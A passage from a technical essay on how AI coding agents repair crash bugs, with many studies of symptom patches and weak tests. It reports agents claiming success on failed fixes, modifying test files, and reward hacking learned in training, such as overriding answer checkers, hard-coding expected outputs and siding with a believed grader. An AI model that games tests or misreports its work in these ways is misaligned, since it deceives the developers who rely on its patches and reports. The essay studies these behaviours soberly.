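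Claude Code reported success on all 19 bugs, but when the researchers ran the tests themselves, they found three cases in which the patched program failed or the agent had modified the test files. One was an infinite loop in Apache ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs. The loop was meant to count the colons in a server address, but every search started from the beginning and found the same colon. Claude Code made one edit, decided it was enough and stopped before checking it against every crashing input. The system with several agents, running GPT-5, fixed the root cause by making each search start after the previous colon. This took 60 calls between its agents, including 15 to an agent that analysed failures.

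An enforced check would have caught Claude Code's mistake, because the program still failed. It would have missed a patch that ended the loop after an arbitrary number of rounds and returned the wrong count, unless a test covered that count.

The instructions may also encourage symptom patches. The study's prompt for the fixed sequence specifies the "fewest lines of code possible", and a guard at the crash site is often shorter than a repair elsewhere. However, the prompt also includes an instruction to preserve existing functionality. The effect is conjecture because the study did not test different wordings.

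### Training on tests

The way developers train the models may also be a cause. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. For programming tasks, the reward often comes from running tests. In a post on X, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) gave his impression, from using the models, that this training had left them "mortally terrified of exceptions".

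Training could teach a model to write symptom patches, which stop a crash without fixing its cause. If the reward comes from replaying the crash, correct patches and symptom patches are rewarded equally. On a bug where the model writes three correct patches for every two symptom patches, the reward does not favor changing that ratio. But on a bug the model cannot repair, only symptom patches are rewarded. The model could learn to write them on such bugs and then do the same on bugs it could have repaired.

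Researchers have measured the more general effect that training on tests makes models exploit those tests. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of exploitation rose from 4% to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In training, models exploited the tests by overriding the code that checked the answer. They had evidently learned more than this one exploit, because on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests showed exploit-like behaviour, such as hard-coding the expected answers.

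*The Verification Horizon* (2026) shows why rewarding agents for passing tests can reinforce shortcuts. In 4.32% of attempts at software tasks, the agent retrieved an existing solution. These attempts succeeded 72.34% of the time, well above the baseline, so they would earn rewards more often than attempts in which the agent solved the task itself.

The most direct evidence about error handling comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader preferred a certain coding style and that users or the developer preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy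 then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader.

One of the three styles was whether to catch exceptions and return a fallback value or let the program fail. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over the three styles and 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in a test of honesty. To complete its task, a late version of the model broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time.

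This is causal evidence that the model's choices came to depend more on what it believed the grader wanted. But the researchers gave the model those beliefs, so the experiment does not show that real graders reward exception handlers or that o3 thought they did. It also did not involve repairing crashes. A repair agent with this tendency would probably write whatever patch it expected to pass the crash replay, but that is an inference.

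### Exception handling in agents' code

If training teaches models to avoid visible failures, their code should suppress more exceptions than people's code does. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) compared 955 files from coding agents with 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. An automatic scanner found 42% more exception-handling problems in the agents' files (263 against 185). Parris suggests that models learn to avoid visible failures because human raters penalise a crash more heavily than a wrong result.

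The other results fit that explanation less well. A model that had learned to hide failures should also return more fallback values and ambiguous nulls, but the counts were almost equal, at 33 against 35 for fallbacks and 30 against 32 for ambiguous return values. The comparison also did not control for what the programs do, and a flagged catch block may be justified. Parris proposes testing the explanation by giving the same tasks to a model before and after training on human feedback.

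Parris also had a language model review three files that had failed 22 of the scanner's checks, and the model passed 17 of the 22. Some may have been false alarms by the scanner, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using a model to judge patches.

Studies of older models found too little error handling. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), three models wrote scripts for 150 prompts about construction safety. GPT-4o-Mini included error handling in 3.3% of its scripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 21.3% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 23.3%. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) also reports that models sometimes left out a needed try-catch block. The habit Karpathy described is not common to all language models. It may have grown with heavier reinforcement learning, but the tasks also differed, and a model can leave error handling out of a short script and still add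 a catch block when asked to stop a crash.

Agents' error handling seems to make their code harder to extend. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), an agent extended code written by either an agent or a person. Subtle differences in input validation and error handling were the clearest predictors of cases where the extension failed on the agent's code but worked on the human's.

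Tests often don't run error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 proposed changes by five coding agents and found that error handling was the most consistently under-tested part. Tests missed as much as 86.0% of it in Java and 81.0% in Python. If a catch block returns the wrong value, the mistake may well go unnoticed until a user runs that line.

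## Why a project's existing tests let these patches pass

Six of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge ran the project's existing tests before submitting a patch. These tests often catch patches that damage ordinary features, but they can do very little to catch a patch that stops a crash with an exception handler, however many tests the project has.

### What a handler changes

Suppose a patch only wraps some code in a handler for one type of exception, E, and we then rerun any test that passed before the patch.

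In most tests, E never reaches the handler, so the program runs the same steps as before and produces the same results, and the test still passes.

If E does reach the handler, it must have passed the same point in the original program and continued up the stack. The test passed there, so something further up must have handled the exception. The test may have required E, as tests in the Java framework JUnit do with `assertThrows`, or a caller may have caught it and done something useful, such as trying a different file format. After the patch, E no longer gets that far, so the test may fail.

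Existing tests can therefore reject a pure handler only if they test what happens when E passes through the patched code. Adding more tests in which no error occurs would not help.

This argument assumes that the tests are deterministic, because a test that depends on timing or random numbers can fail after any patch. It also assumes that the tests check what the program computes rather than its source code or running time, and that the patch adds only the handler. Real patches often change more. For example, to put a declaration inside a `try` block, an agent may have to move it or give the variable a starting value, which can change ordinary runs. The argument can also fail for programs with several threads. If E ended a background thread unnoticed during a test, the handler might keep that thread alive and change the outcome, even though no code was in place to deal with E.

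Existing tests are even less likely to reject such a patch when the bug was found by fuzzing. A well-written fuzzing harness already catches the exceptions that the program is documented to raise on bad input. The remaining exceptions are mostly unplanned, and developers have little reason to write tests that require them. A patch that catches exception E in a top-level handler is less likely still to fail a test, because few callers above the handler could have relied on E.

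The same reasoning applies to a guard in C whose condition is true only when the program is about to access memory illegally, such as `if (g->count > 8) return 0;` in the temperature program. If the project runs its tests with a sanitizer, any test that met the condition would have crashed before the patch, so no test that passed before the patch can fail because of the guard. Without a sanitizer, a test might have passed while the program read outside the array, but only if its checks allowed a meaningless average.

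Deleting a check has a similarly narrow effect, because it changes only the runs in which the check would have fired. Deleting a feature, or returning early on a common path, changes runs in which nothing was wrong. An ordinary test can catch that if it runs the affected code and checks a result that the patch changes.

### Five patches and five tests

The following invented Java method counts the pages a user has chosen to print. The input `7` means one page, `2-6` means five pages, and `7-` means every page from 7 to the end.

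```java
static int pageCount(String s, int lastPage) {
    String[] ends = s.split("-");                       // the fault
    int first = Integer.parseInt(ends[0]);
    if (!s.contains("-")) return 1;
    int end = ends[1].isEmpty() ? lastPage              // the crash
                                : Integer.parseInt(ends[1]);
    return end - first + 1;
}
```

Java's `split` drops empty strings at the end, so splitting `7-` gives an array with only one element, and `ends[1]` throws an `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException`. The programmer assumed that `split` would return `7` and an empty string. For malformed input such as `2-x`, the method is supposed to throw a `NumberFormatException`, which the harness catches.

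An agent could stop the crash in many ways without fixing its cause. It could wrap the whole body in a handler that catches `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException` and returns 0, or catch `RuntimeException` instead, which includes `NumberFormatException`. It could add `if (ends.length < 2) return 0;` directly after the split. It could also delete support for ranges, so that the method returns 1 whenever the input starts with a page number. The correct fix is `s.split("-", -1)`, which keeps the empty string.

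For a document of ten pages, the results are as follows. The brackets show what the method returned when a test rejected the patch.

| Test | Narrow handler | Broad handler | Early return | Ranges deleted | True fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash replay: `7-` must not crash | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Ordinary input: `2-6` must give 5 | passes | passes | passes | rejected (1) | passes |
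| Malformed input: `2-x` must throw `NumberFormatException` | passes | rejected (0) | passes | rejected (1) | passes |
| Crashing input with its result: `7-` must give 4 | rejected (0) | rejected (0) | rejected (0) | rejected (1) | passes |
| Neighbouring input: `7` must give 1 | passes | passes | rejected (0) | passes | passes |

The original program passes the tests for `2-6`, `2-x` and `7`, so the project could have had all three before anyone found the bug. Every bad patch except the narrow handler fails at least one of them. The broad handler fails only because one of the three tests checks error behaviour.

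The early return fails on `7` because a single page also produces an array with one element, so it meets the condition. If the agent had written `if (s.endsWith("-")) return 0;`, the patch would have produced the same results as the narrow handler. A narrow guard is harder for tests to catch than a loose one, even though it leaves the same fault in place.

Only the test that requires 4 for `7-` rejects all four bad patches. This test can't have been among the project's passing tests, because the original program crashes on that input. Somebody has to write it after the bug appears, and the fuzzer doesn't supply the expected result. Yu and colleagues have measured how many patches get through because such a test is missing.

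### Whether projects test their errors

Existing tests catch broad exception handlers better when more of the tests involve errors, but tests often miss error handling. Code can then stop reporting errors without anyone noticing. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) describe an accidental case in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, a study of regression bugs, in which a change to a program breaks something that used to work. The developers of univocity-parsers, a Java library that reads tables stored as text, changed a method to return an exception instead of throwing it. Another method was then supposed to throw it, but did so only if cleaning up after the error also failed. Normally the cleanup succeeded, so the exception was lost as if a handler had caught and discarded it, and the caller had no sign that parsing had failed.

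Ho and colleagues started from tests that developers added along with a fix, and included a Java bug only if the faulty version passed every test except those that expose the bug. The version of the parser that discarded errors therefore passed all its other tests. The case shows that a real project's tests can miss discarded errors, but it can't show how often they do, because the bugs were selected this way.

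An agent could write the missing tests, but tests written by models also tend to handle exceptions poorly. *BreakGuard* (2026), which uses generated tests to detect library updates that break a program, reports that about 80% of these tests contain assertions. However, models also tend to put the call inside a try-catch block. If the call throws an exception, the catch block checks nothing significant and the test passes. Such a test cannot require an exception, so it may well accept a patch that suppresses one. *BreakGuard* recommends telling models to let unexpected exceptions fail the test, or removing overly broad handlers from the tests afterwards. To reject a patch that suppresses an exception, a test would also have to state which exception it requires.

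Coverage measurements can show where tests are missing. *SWE-ABS* (2026) finds the code related to the developers' fix and has a model write tests for the lines that current tests don't run. It also looks for tests that are too specific to that fix, such as those that check the exact wording of an error message, because they could reject a valid alternative fix. For a patch that adds a handler, a coverage report would probably show that many tests run the `try` part and none run the `catch` part. This is an easy way to spot the gap, but it doesn't show what the `catch` part should do.

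### Test overfitting before language models

GenProg, one of the best-known early repair systems, altered programs largely at random and kept the changes that passed the tests. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the bugs.

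These patches passed partly because the tests checked very little. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, an image library, 73 checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, so a patched program could write a ruined image and pass. The `exit(0)` guards by Zheng and colleagues could pass scripts like these even if they stopped the program on a valid image. For the PHP language, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version. If that version crashed, GenProg could count the crash as a success.

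When Qi and colleagues compared the patched programs' outputs with the correct ones, only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches passed. Of those, 104 amounted to deleting one piece of code or inserting one `return` or `exit`. Often, the test that exposed the fault was the only one that used the faulty feature, so a patch could pass all the tests by removing that feature. In gzip, a compression program, this removed the ability to decompress non-empty files.

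Qi and colleagues also found patches that deleted checks. In libtiff, a faulty check against integer overflow fired when it should not have, and the patches removed the whole check. No test required the check to fire correctly, so the tests still passed, but the program regained an old vulnerability that lets a remote attacker run code. Like handlers, these patches passed because they broke only runs in which the program should have reported an error.

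Qi and colleagues built Kali to see how far deletion alone would go. It can only remove statements, insert a `return`, or force a condition to be always true or always false. Kali produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, while GenProg produced plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two.

They then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. In the earlier formula, better tests raised *d*, the chance of rejecting a bad patch, but could not raise *c*, the chance of writing a correct one. Current language models write correct patches far more often than GenProg did, so rejecting one of their bad patches is more likely to lead to a correct one.

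In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured how well patches did on tests that the repair system had not used (*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*). They ran GenProg on 778 faulty versions of small programs by first-year students, giving it one set of tests for each program and judging its patches with another. The median patch passed all of the first set and 75% of the second. They called this overfitting, a machine-learning term for a solution that fits the examples used to build it but fails on others.

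Patches were better when the first set of tests covered more of the program. But when a program already passed most of its tests, repair was about as likely to break something as to fix something. A mature project with a single crash also passes most of its tests, but the programs studied were only around 20 lines long, so they are a weak guide to mature projects. Students who repaired their own programs overfitted about as badly as the tools.

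More test coverage helps catch patches that change ordinary runs, but it doesn't help catch a pure handler unless the added tests trigger errors. Smith and colleagues mention that the unpatched program could sometimes supply the expected results for automatically generated tests. The unpatched program passes these tests by construction, so they have the same limitation as the project's existing tests.

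### Weak tests in the repair of regression bugs

Recent studies have found similar gaps with language models. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced developers' changes to open-source projects with model-written ones and ran the projects' tests. GPT-4o's code passed in 124 of 143 cases, but the paper warns that a failed bug fix may go unnoticed because the relevant test is missing. One of the failures it lists is the empty patch, which changes nothing and so passes every test the original program passed.

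Ho and colleagues gave their models better tests than a crash replay. Each of their 200 bugs, 150 in Java and 50 in Python, has at least one failing test that checks for the program's intended behavior. A handler that returns `null` would usually fail such a test. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both from 2024, could make ten attempts at each bug. Ho and colleagues then compared the plausible patches with the developers' fixes by hand.

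On the Java bugs, GPT-4o produced 35 plausible patches without feedback, 13 of them correct. When it could see which tests its previous attempt had failed, it produced 60, but only 18 were correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 28 to 41 plausible patches and from 8 to 9 correct ones. The feedback mostly helped the models pass the tests. Huang and colleagues' crash replay tool had much the same effect on kernel patches.

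Ho and colleagues classified the causes of 59 unsuccessful repairs produced by their best-performing setup, GPT-4o with feedback and a description of the change that had introduced the bug. They attributed 26 to a wrong diagnosis, 14 to weak tests, 12 to information the model did not have and 7 to excessive changes. Weak tests account for 24% of the sample, but their share among plausible patches must be higher, because the sample also includes repairs that never passed the tests.

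In one of the 14, a method was supposed to return a minimum size but calculated a maximum in two places. GPT-4o corrected one of them. The other was inside a block that runs only if a certain file exists, and GPT-4o deleted the whole block. The patch passed because the test never creates that file and so never reaches the code that was deleted. A test with the file in place could have caught the deletion.

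Another case is closer to the symptom patches that agents write for crashes. A program that decodes messages from a device needed one guard, to check that at least two bytes remained before it read a status code. GPT-4o added six guards. One of them skips the device's time, a four-byte number, if fewer than four bytes remain. If two or three bytes remain, the program now reads the first two bytes of the time as the status code and stores a wrong position. No test contains a message cut off at that point. Ho and colleagues classify this as an excessive change, although a missing test also let it through.

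### Patches that pass only one kind of test

Two studies from 2026 ran functional tests and security tests separately. A security test attempts an exploit and passes if the exploit no longer works. For a crash bug, crash replay is the security test, but most of the vulnerabilities in these studies were not crash bugs.

In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a Gemini Flash model write roughly five patches for each of 64 Java vulnerabilities. The model received the code and the type of weakness, but it had no tests to run and only one attempt at each patch. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested five repair agents with four models on 41 vulnerabilities in software that uses a language model. In these programs, an attacker can get the language model to produce harmful output, such as a malicious database query, which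 the program then executes.

| Tests passed | Al-Maamari: patches | Ma and colleagues: attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Security and functional | 79 | 201 |
| Functional only | 33 | 219 |
| Security only | 1 | 120 |
| Neither | 164 | 53 |

Another 42 of Al-Maamari's patches did not compile. Most of the remaining attempts in the other study produced no patch or one that did not build.

Functional tests alone would have accepted 112 patches in Al-Maamari's study, including 33 that were still open to the exploit. In Ma and colleagues' study, they would have accepted 420 patches, including 219 that left a vulnerability. Al-Maamari found this especially often with faulty permissions, where seven of 20 patches passed every functional test but remained insecure. A missing permission check makes no difference to a user who has permission, so tests of permitted actions can't detect it.

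The table also shows that functional tests rejected one of the 80 patches that had passed the security tests in Al-Maamari's study. The other 79 may have been good repairs, or the tests may have missed their faults. Al-Maamari calls them correct, but they only had to pass the tests and an automatic scan for suspicious code, so they are plausible patches in the sense used here. The "neither" row may make the model look worse than it was. The median patch passed 99.9% of the functional tests, so many patches in that row probably failed only a few.

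Functional tests were much more useful in the other study, where they rejected 120 of the 321 patches that had passed the security tests. Ma and colleagues had chosen tests for the affected features and written additional ones. A crude patch for the kind of vulnerability they studied also interferes with normal use. In LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data, an attacker could use the database command `ATTACH` to create files. An agent blocked queries containing that word, including harmless ones that used "attach" as a name. The developers instead made the database refuse the operation itself. A functional test can catch the agent's patch because it blocks valid queries.

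Ma and colleagues kept a functional test only if it passed both before and after the developers' fix. This sensibly avoids tests that only one particular repair can pass. For crash bugs, though, it would also remove any test that checks for the right result on the crashing input, because the original program fails that test. The remaining tests could reject a pure handler only by checking for an error that the program reports both before and after the fix.

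The researchers also tried several variants of each exploit. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program that displayed unsafe web code from a model, an agent's patch blocked three variants. A fourth got through because the program handled already formatted messages in a separate code path that the agent had not changed. If the researchers had tested only one of the three blocked variants, they would have accepted the patch.

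## How often it happens for planted and for unplanned bugs

In the AI Cyber Challenge final, PATCHISLAND submitted 42 patches, and the organisers accepted 31. Kim and colleagues later reviewed all 42 by hand. They separated patches for intended vulnerabilities, which the organisers had planted, from patches for unintended ones.

| Kind of bug | Patches | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
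| Intended | 28 | 27 | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unintended | 14 | 4 | 10 | 71.4% |

PATCHISLAND tried to run the same checks on every patch before submission, which were to compile the program, replay the crash and run the tests. Patches that passed were nearly always correct for planted bugs but usually wrong for unplanned ones.

Kim and colleagues report the two error rates as 1/33 and 10/14, but the denominators are not the same kind of quantity. The 33 is the number of planted bugs their system found, including some for which it never produced a plausible patch, while the 14 is a number of patches. The table divides by patches in both rows.

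### How firm the difference is

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. Suppose someone dealt the 11 wrong patches at random among the 42. The probability that at least ten would land among the 14 patches for unintended bugs is

`[C(11,10) × C(31,4) + C(11,11) × C(31,3)] / C(42,14) ≈ 0.000007`

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first term counts the deals in which ten wrong patches and four correct ones make up the 14, and the second counts those with all eleven wrong patches and three correct ones.

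The test assumes the patches are independent, but they are not, because one system wrote them all and several concern the same projects. A wrong patch can also lead to a second patch for the same fault, if the fuzzer finds a crashing input that the first patch does not stop and PATCHISLAND treats it as a new bug. This probably happened, because the organisers credited the system with 43 distinct vulnerabilities, 33 of them planted, which leaves only about ten unintended ones for 14 patches.

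Counting bugs instead of patches would weaken the result but not remove it. If the ten wrong patches were for six bugs and the four correct ones for four others, the comparison would be 6 of 10 against 1 of 28, and the probability would rise to about 0.0005.

The rates are much less certain than the fact that they differ. Even if the patches were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 42% to 92% for the unintended bugs and nearly zero to 18% for the planted bugs.

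The 71.4% is also not a rate of exception handlers, because Kim and colleagues do not count how many of the 11 wrong patches were handlers. They print one as an example and say such cases are more common for unintended bugs. Some of the other wrong patches may have deleted a feature, or fixed the fault and broken something else.

### What "unintended" includes

The unintended bugs include both the organisers' accidental flaws and zero-days, which are flaws in the real software that its developers did not yet know about. Kim and colleagues report that their system found two zero-days in the final. If that count is complete, most of the 14 patches were for the organisers' accidental flaws, and the 71.4% is a poor guide to bugs in ordinary development. But the boundary between the two kinds is unclear. Zhang and colleagues count 25 zero-days across all seven teams, and that total may include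 accidental flaws because they sort the contest's bugs only into planted ones and zero-days.

One of the four correct patches fixed a zero-day in PDFBox, a Java library for reading PDF files. The pages of a PDF form a tree, and a page can inherit a setting such as its size from the node above it. PDFBox looked for a missing setting by asking the parent node, then the parent's parent, and so on. In a malformed file, a node can be its own ancestor. The search then never ends, and the program crashes when it runs out of stack space. In simplified form, the patched method looks like this:

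```java
static Object inherited(Node node, String key, Set<Node> visited) {
    if (node == null || visited.contains(node))
        return null;                       // new: stop if the tree loops
    visited.add(node);                     // new: remember this node
    Object value = node.get(key);
    if (value != null) return value;
    return inherited(node.parent(), key, visited);
}
```

This patch returns `null` on the crashing input, as the catch block around the JSON parser does. But here `null` already meant that no ancestor has the setting, which is true once the search has visited every node in the loop without finding it. The patch removes the faulty assumption that every chain of parents ends. A symptom patch might have caught the stack overflow, or stopped after an arbitrary number of steps and lost settings in files with very deep trees.

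PDFBox's developers merged the same change as PATCHISLAND's patch, apart from one blank line. Someone had suggested it to them after PATCHISLAND generated its patch, while the organisers were still evaluating the contest. Kim and colleagues cannot tell whether the suggestion came from their system, so the repair may not have been reached independently, but the maintainers did accept it.

### Whether missing tests explain the gap

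Kim and colleagues believe PATCHISLAND did badly on unintended bugs because these had no functional tests. The contest's rules make it possible to partly check this explanation.

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), each challenge had one or more functional tests, which could include the project's public tests and others written by the organisers. A repair system was not guaranteed a standard way to run these tests, so teams had to prepare for both cases. But when a system submitted a patch, the organisers' server built the patched program and ran all the available tests, and the system could check the submission's status during the round. A patch that built but failed a test did not lower the team's accuracy. DARPA wanted systems to be able to revise a patch as a developer does after a project's automatic tests fail.

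So the systems could use the organisers' tests even where they could not run them directly, by submitting a patch, waiting for its status and trying again. The status was much less informative than a local test run, because it didn't have to identify the failing test. The systems learned whether the patch had fixed the vulnerability only after the deadline.

The server ran the project's available functional tests on every patch, including patches for unintended bugs, but nobody had written a test with those bugs in mind. For a planted bug, the organisers knew which code they had changed and what it was supposed to do. In some challenges they had also added features, and a patch that deleted such a feature would fail a test of it.

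#### Five patches that the official count leaves out

The official figures suggest that some of PATCHISLAND's patches failed the organisers' tests. Zhang and colleagues include 37 patches in the team's accuracy score, five fewer than the 42 it submitted. Under the rules, the main reason to exclude a patch is that it builds but fails a functional test. If that is what happened, five of the 11 wrong patches passed whatever tests PATCHISLAND had run and then failed the organisers' tests. The missing-test explanation would then hold for those five in a modified form, because the tests existed but the system either could not run them or did not act on the results.

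The other six wrong patches presumably passed the organisers' functional tests, because the rules would otherwise have left them out too. This is uncertain, since Zhang and colleagues also mention leaving out duplicates. The pattern extends to other teams, as the seven systems submitted 283 patches and only 202 count towards their accuracy.

#### What the organisers checked besides the tests

To score, a patch also had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had collected for the same vulnerability. These inputs, which DARPA calls variants, can expose a patch that blocks only one route to the fault. Such patches seem to be common. In *P2Patch* (2026), a study of exploit-guided repair, 41% of runs produced a patch that blocked the original crashing input but failed on a later one for the same vulnerability.

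This check was probably weaker for unintended bugs. The organisers had prepared crashing inputs for the bugs they planted, but for most unintended ones they had to rely on inputs the teams found. The check also does little to catch patches that add a top-level exception handler, because the handler prevents a crash from every variant that reaches the fault through the same call and triggers the same type of exception.

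The organisers therefore needed to read the patches as well. Their rules prohibit unrealistic patches that hide a problem. DARPA gives the example of a program that frees the same block of memory twice, and a patch that removes every call to `free`. The patched program would no longer crash from the double free, but it would never release any memory.

#### Wrong patches for planted bugs that had tests

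If tests made the difference, agents should write few wrong patches for planted bugs when the tests are available. Zhang and colleagues gave all 63 planted bugs to two agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, one of the agents inside PATCHISLAND. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received the organisers' crashing inputs. Each agent ran three times on every bug. Patches had to compile, survive the crash replay and pass the functional tests. Two reviewers then independently checked whether the passing patches were correct.

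| Agent | Bugs with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Bugs with a patch that the reviewers accepted | Share with none accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 37.7% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 45.6% |

The numbers in the last column add up only as shares of bugs, though Zhang and colleagues describe them as shares of patches. Claude Code, for example, produced a correct patch for 33 bugs and only wrong patches for another 20.

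These agents had the functional tests and the bugs were planted, yet the reviewers found no correct patch for about four in ten of the bugs that seemed solved. That is far above the 3.6% for PATCHISLAND. The experiment used an older model and included planted bugs that PATCHISLAND never found, some of which may be harder. PATCHISLAND also had more checks, such as a language model that judged whether a patch addressed the root cause. But the comparison rules out the simple explanation that agents reliably write correct patches when the bug is planted and they have functional tests.

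When a bug made the program loop forever, the agents often patched only the symptom, adding a fixed limit on the number of rounds and leaving the faulty loop condition alone. Other patches fixed the crash but broke related behaviour. One patch to libavif, an image library, produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures because the conversion of each pixel depends on its neighbours. Another, to a program that unpacks archives, stopped it from writing files outside the target folder but rewrote harmless relative links as absolute ones. No functional test covered either effect.

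### Other differences between the two groups of bugs

The planted bugs may have been easier to repair. For 36 of the 63, at least one of Zhang and colleagues' two basic agents wrote a correct patch. These were typically bugs where the sanitizer report pointed to the root cause and the surrounding code was enough to work out the repair, such as a missing bounds check or an unsafe setting in an XML parser. A few planted bugs were artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag", which the agent only had to delete.

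The types of bug also differed, especially in Java. Of the 15 Java zero-days that Zhang and colleagues list, eight were stack overflows and six were memory exhaustion. The planted Java bugs were more varied and included many path traversals and injections, which have well-known repairs. Memory exhaustion has no standard repair. The developer has to decide how large an input the program should accept, and an agent can stop the crash with almost any limit. The PDFBox patch was correct partly because that stack overflow came from a loop in the data, so no limit was needed.

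In some challenges, the organisers also gave the systems a recent code change and asked only for vulnerabilities that it had introduced or exposed. The changes that contained planted bugs were 163 to 1,407 lines long, so a repair agent had few places to look. These challenges contained 21 of the 33 planted bugs that PATCHISLAND found.

But the hint cannot explain the whole gap. The other 12 planted bugs were in challenges that covered an entire codebase, and PATCHISLAND correctly patched nine of them. It missed the other three because a broken link in the source code of systemd, a Linux system manager, stopped it from starting on that project. According to Kim and colleagues' table, it therefore made no wrong repairs in this group.

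#### Bugs outside the project's own code

The rules allowed a patch to modify only the challenge's source code. The organisers planted their bugs there, so a system could always change the faulty code. An unplanned bug could be in an external library that the project used, and then no correct patch was possible. A system that kept trying would eventually submit a symptom patch or nothing.

This may be what happened with the catch block around the JSON parser, since Kim and colleagues place the fault inside a library call. They do not report how many of the ten wrong patches were for faults in dependencies. If most were, the high error rate would be weak evidence of how well the agents repair faults they can reach, although it would still matter to a maintainer who received the patches.

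#### Who judged the patches

Kim and colleagues judged patches from a system they had built, and they already knew how many the organisers had accepted. They counted 31 correct patches, the same as the official count, so they could not have made the overall result look much better. But they relied on their own judgement to classify bugs as intended or unintended and to decide which patches in each group were wrong.

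They classified the crashing inputs objectively, by replaying each one on a program with the organisers' reference repair. If the crash was gone, the input belonged to that planted bug. This sorted 99 of 122 inputs. Some of their contest logs were missing, so mistakes are possible, but a few mistakes would not change the conclusion. If three of the wrong patches for unintended bugs were really for planted ones, the error rates would be 7 of 11 for planted bugs and 4 of 31 for unintended ones, and chance would still produce such a gap only about three times in a thousand.

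A subtler problem is that only the planted bugs, not the unintended ones, had a reference repair, which shows a reviewer what the organisers thought the program should do. A reviewer who has to work that out without a reference may reject an acceptable repair or accept a bad one. It is hard to say which mistake would be more common.

### The other teams' rejected patches

The official results for other teams cannot confirm the gap, because Zhang and colleagues do not divide rejected patches by kind of bug. Of the 202 patches that counted towards accuracy, the organisers rejected 103. Fuzzing Brain submitted 46 of these and Theori 43, many of them probably duplicates. Team Atlanta had six rejected patches, Trail of Bits five, Lacrosse two, 42-b3yond-6ug one and Shellphish none.

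A comparison by bug is less informative. Between them, the teams patched 12 of the 25 zero-days (48%) and 43 of the 63 planted bugs (68%). The count of 43 comes from the experiment with the two basic agents, where the teams patched 27 of the 36 bugs that those agents could repair and 16 that the agents could not. The rate for planted bugs would be even higher without the ones that nobody found.

The gap of 20 points is in the same direction as PATCHISLAND's results, but in samples this small it could be chance. The figures also don't measure how often submitted patches were wrong, since a team may have left a zero-day unpatched because its system crashed or ran out of time.

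### Real and artificial vulnerabilities in Java

Unplanned bugs are usually unfamiliar to the model, meaning that no one had published a repair when the model was trained. Two studies tested models on unfamiliar bugs, but each used a different kind.

Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, started with 15 publicly known vulnerabilities in Java projects. Each had a developers' repair and at least one test that fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one. They added artificial vulnerabilities from an earlier project, in which a small language model had changed the repaired code. For example, one repair checked whether a web address contained the `..` that lets an attacker leave a folder. The artificial version checks a different variable, so the check never finds anything. Only about 4% of the generated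 changes made the same tests fail with the same error messages as the original vulnerability. The study uses the 41 of these that belong to the 15 known vulnerabilities.

Fourteen models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, each got the faulty function and one attempt to fix it, without seeing the rest of the program or running any tests. For eight of the 15 real vulnerabilities (53%) and ten of the 41 artificial ones (24%), at least one model wrote a patch that passed the tests. Every model had a higher success rate on the real vulnerabilities (20% to 47%) than on the artificial ones (2% to 20%).

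The two studies measure different things, so this result is not the reverse of PATCHISLAND's, even though the models here did worse on the bugs that someone had made on purpose. Garg and colleagues report how often a patch passed the tests, and they acknowledge that such a patch may not be a complete repair. Kim and colleagues report how often a patch that had already passed was wrong. An agent's patches for one type of bug can pass the tests often even if most of the passing patches are wrong.

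Memorisation is a likely reason the models did better on real vulnerabilities, which became public between 2013 and 2019. Every model exactly reproduced the developers' two-line fix for one of them, a weakness in an encryption library. A memorised fix may not work on an artificial version of a bug.

But much of the gap comes from how the artificial vulnerabilities are distributed across the real ones they are based on. Three of the 15 real vulnerabilities account for 23 of the 41 artificial versions, and no model repaired any of these three or their versions. One of the three needs a library upgrade as well as a code change, and a model that sees only a single function cannot upgrade the library. Without these three groups, the models repaired eight of 12 real vulnerabilities (67%) and ten of 18 artificial ones (56%). These remaining results are only weak evidence that artificial vulnerabilities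 are harder to repair, and all the models are now old.

### Six newly disclosed vulnerabilities

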